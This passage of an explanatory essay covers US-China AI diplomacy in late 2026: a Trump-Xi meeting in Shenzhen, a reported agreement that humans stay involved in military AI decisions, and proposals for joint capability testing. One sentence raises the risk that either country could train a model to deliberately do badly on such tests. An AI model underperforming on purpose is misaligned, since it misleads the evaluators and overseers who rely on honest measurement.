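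Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its rule on renting chips. Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering. The Chinese account of the meeting said there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

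Bessent announced the most specific result a day later, telling CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered decisions to use nuclear weapons. Another Trump–Xi meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

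The gap affects these talks too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose remarks VOA reported, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Anthropic similarly expects talks to go best when the American advantage is large. But a country far behind may see a proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep it there. Global Times attacked Amodei's first essay as an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

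### Measuring the gap together

Washington and Beijing could make both kinds of error less likely by testing models together. They might agree on a set of private tasks and watch each other run them. CAISI and UK AISI have already assessed a Chinese model together, though they belong to allied governments. Beijing would probably learn more than Washington from joint testing, because Americans can already download most leading Chinese models, while nobody outside the American companies can test the models those companies haven't released.

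In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is safest, which is a reason for caution about measuring the gap. If joint tests showed that China was only a month behind, both sides would have more reason to rush. But the two countries already have estimates of each other's position, and the large public errors since 2025 have mostly made China look closer than it is. Correcting those errors should reduce the pressure on American developers. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

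Joint tests also have practical risks. Developers could train on tasks that leaked, and detailed results on cyberattacks could show each side where the other was weak. Either country could enter a weaker model than its best, or train a model to deliberately do badly. In Cold War arms control, satellites partly addressed cheating by letting each side count the other's missile silos. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, but they can't show what is being trained inside it.

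A more limited exchange would avoid some of these problems. The two governments could tell each other whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, such as the ability to attack a defended network without human help, and what precautions its developer had taken. Each would learn more about the other's safety work without learning how their best models rank.
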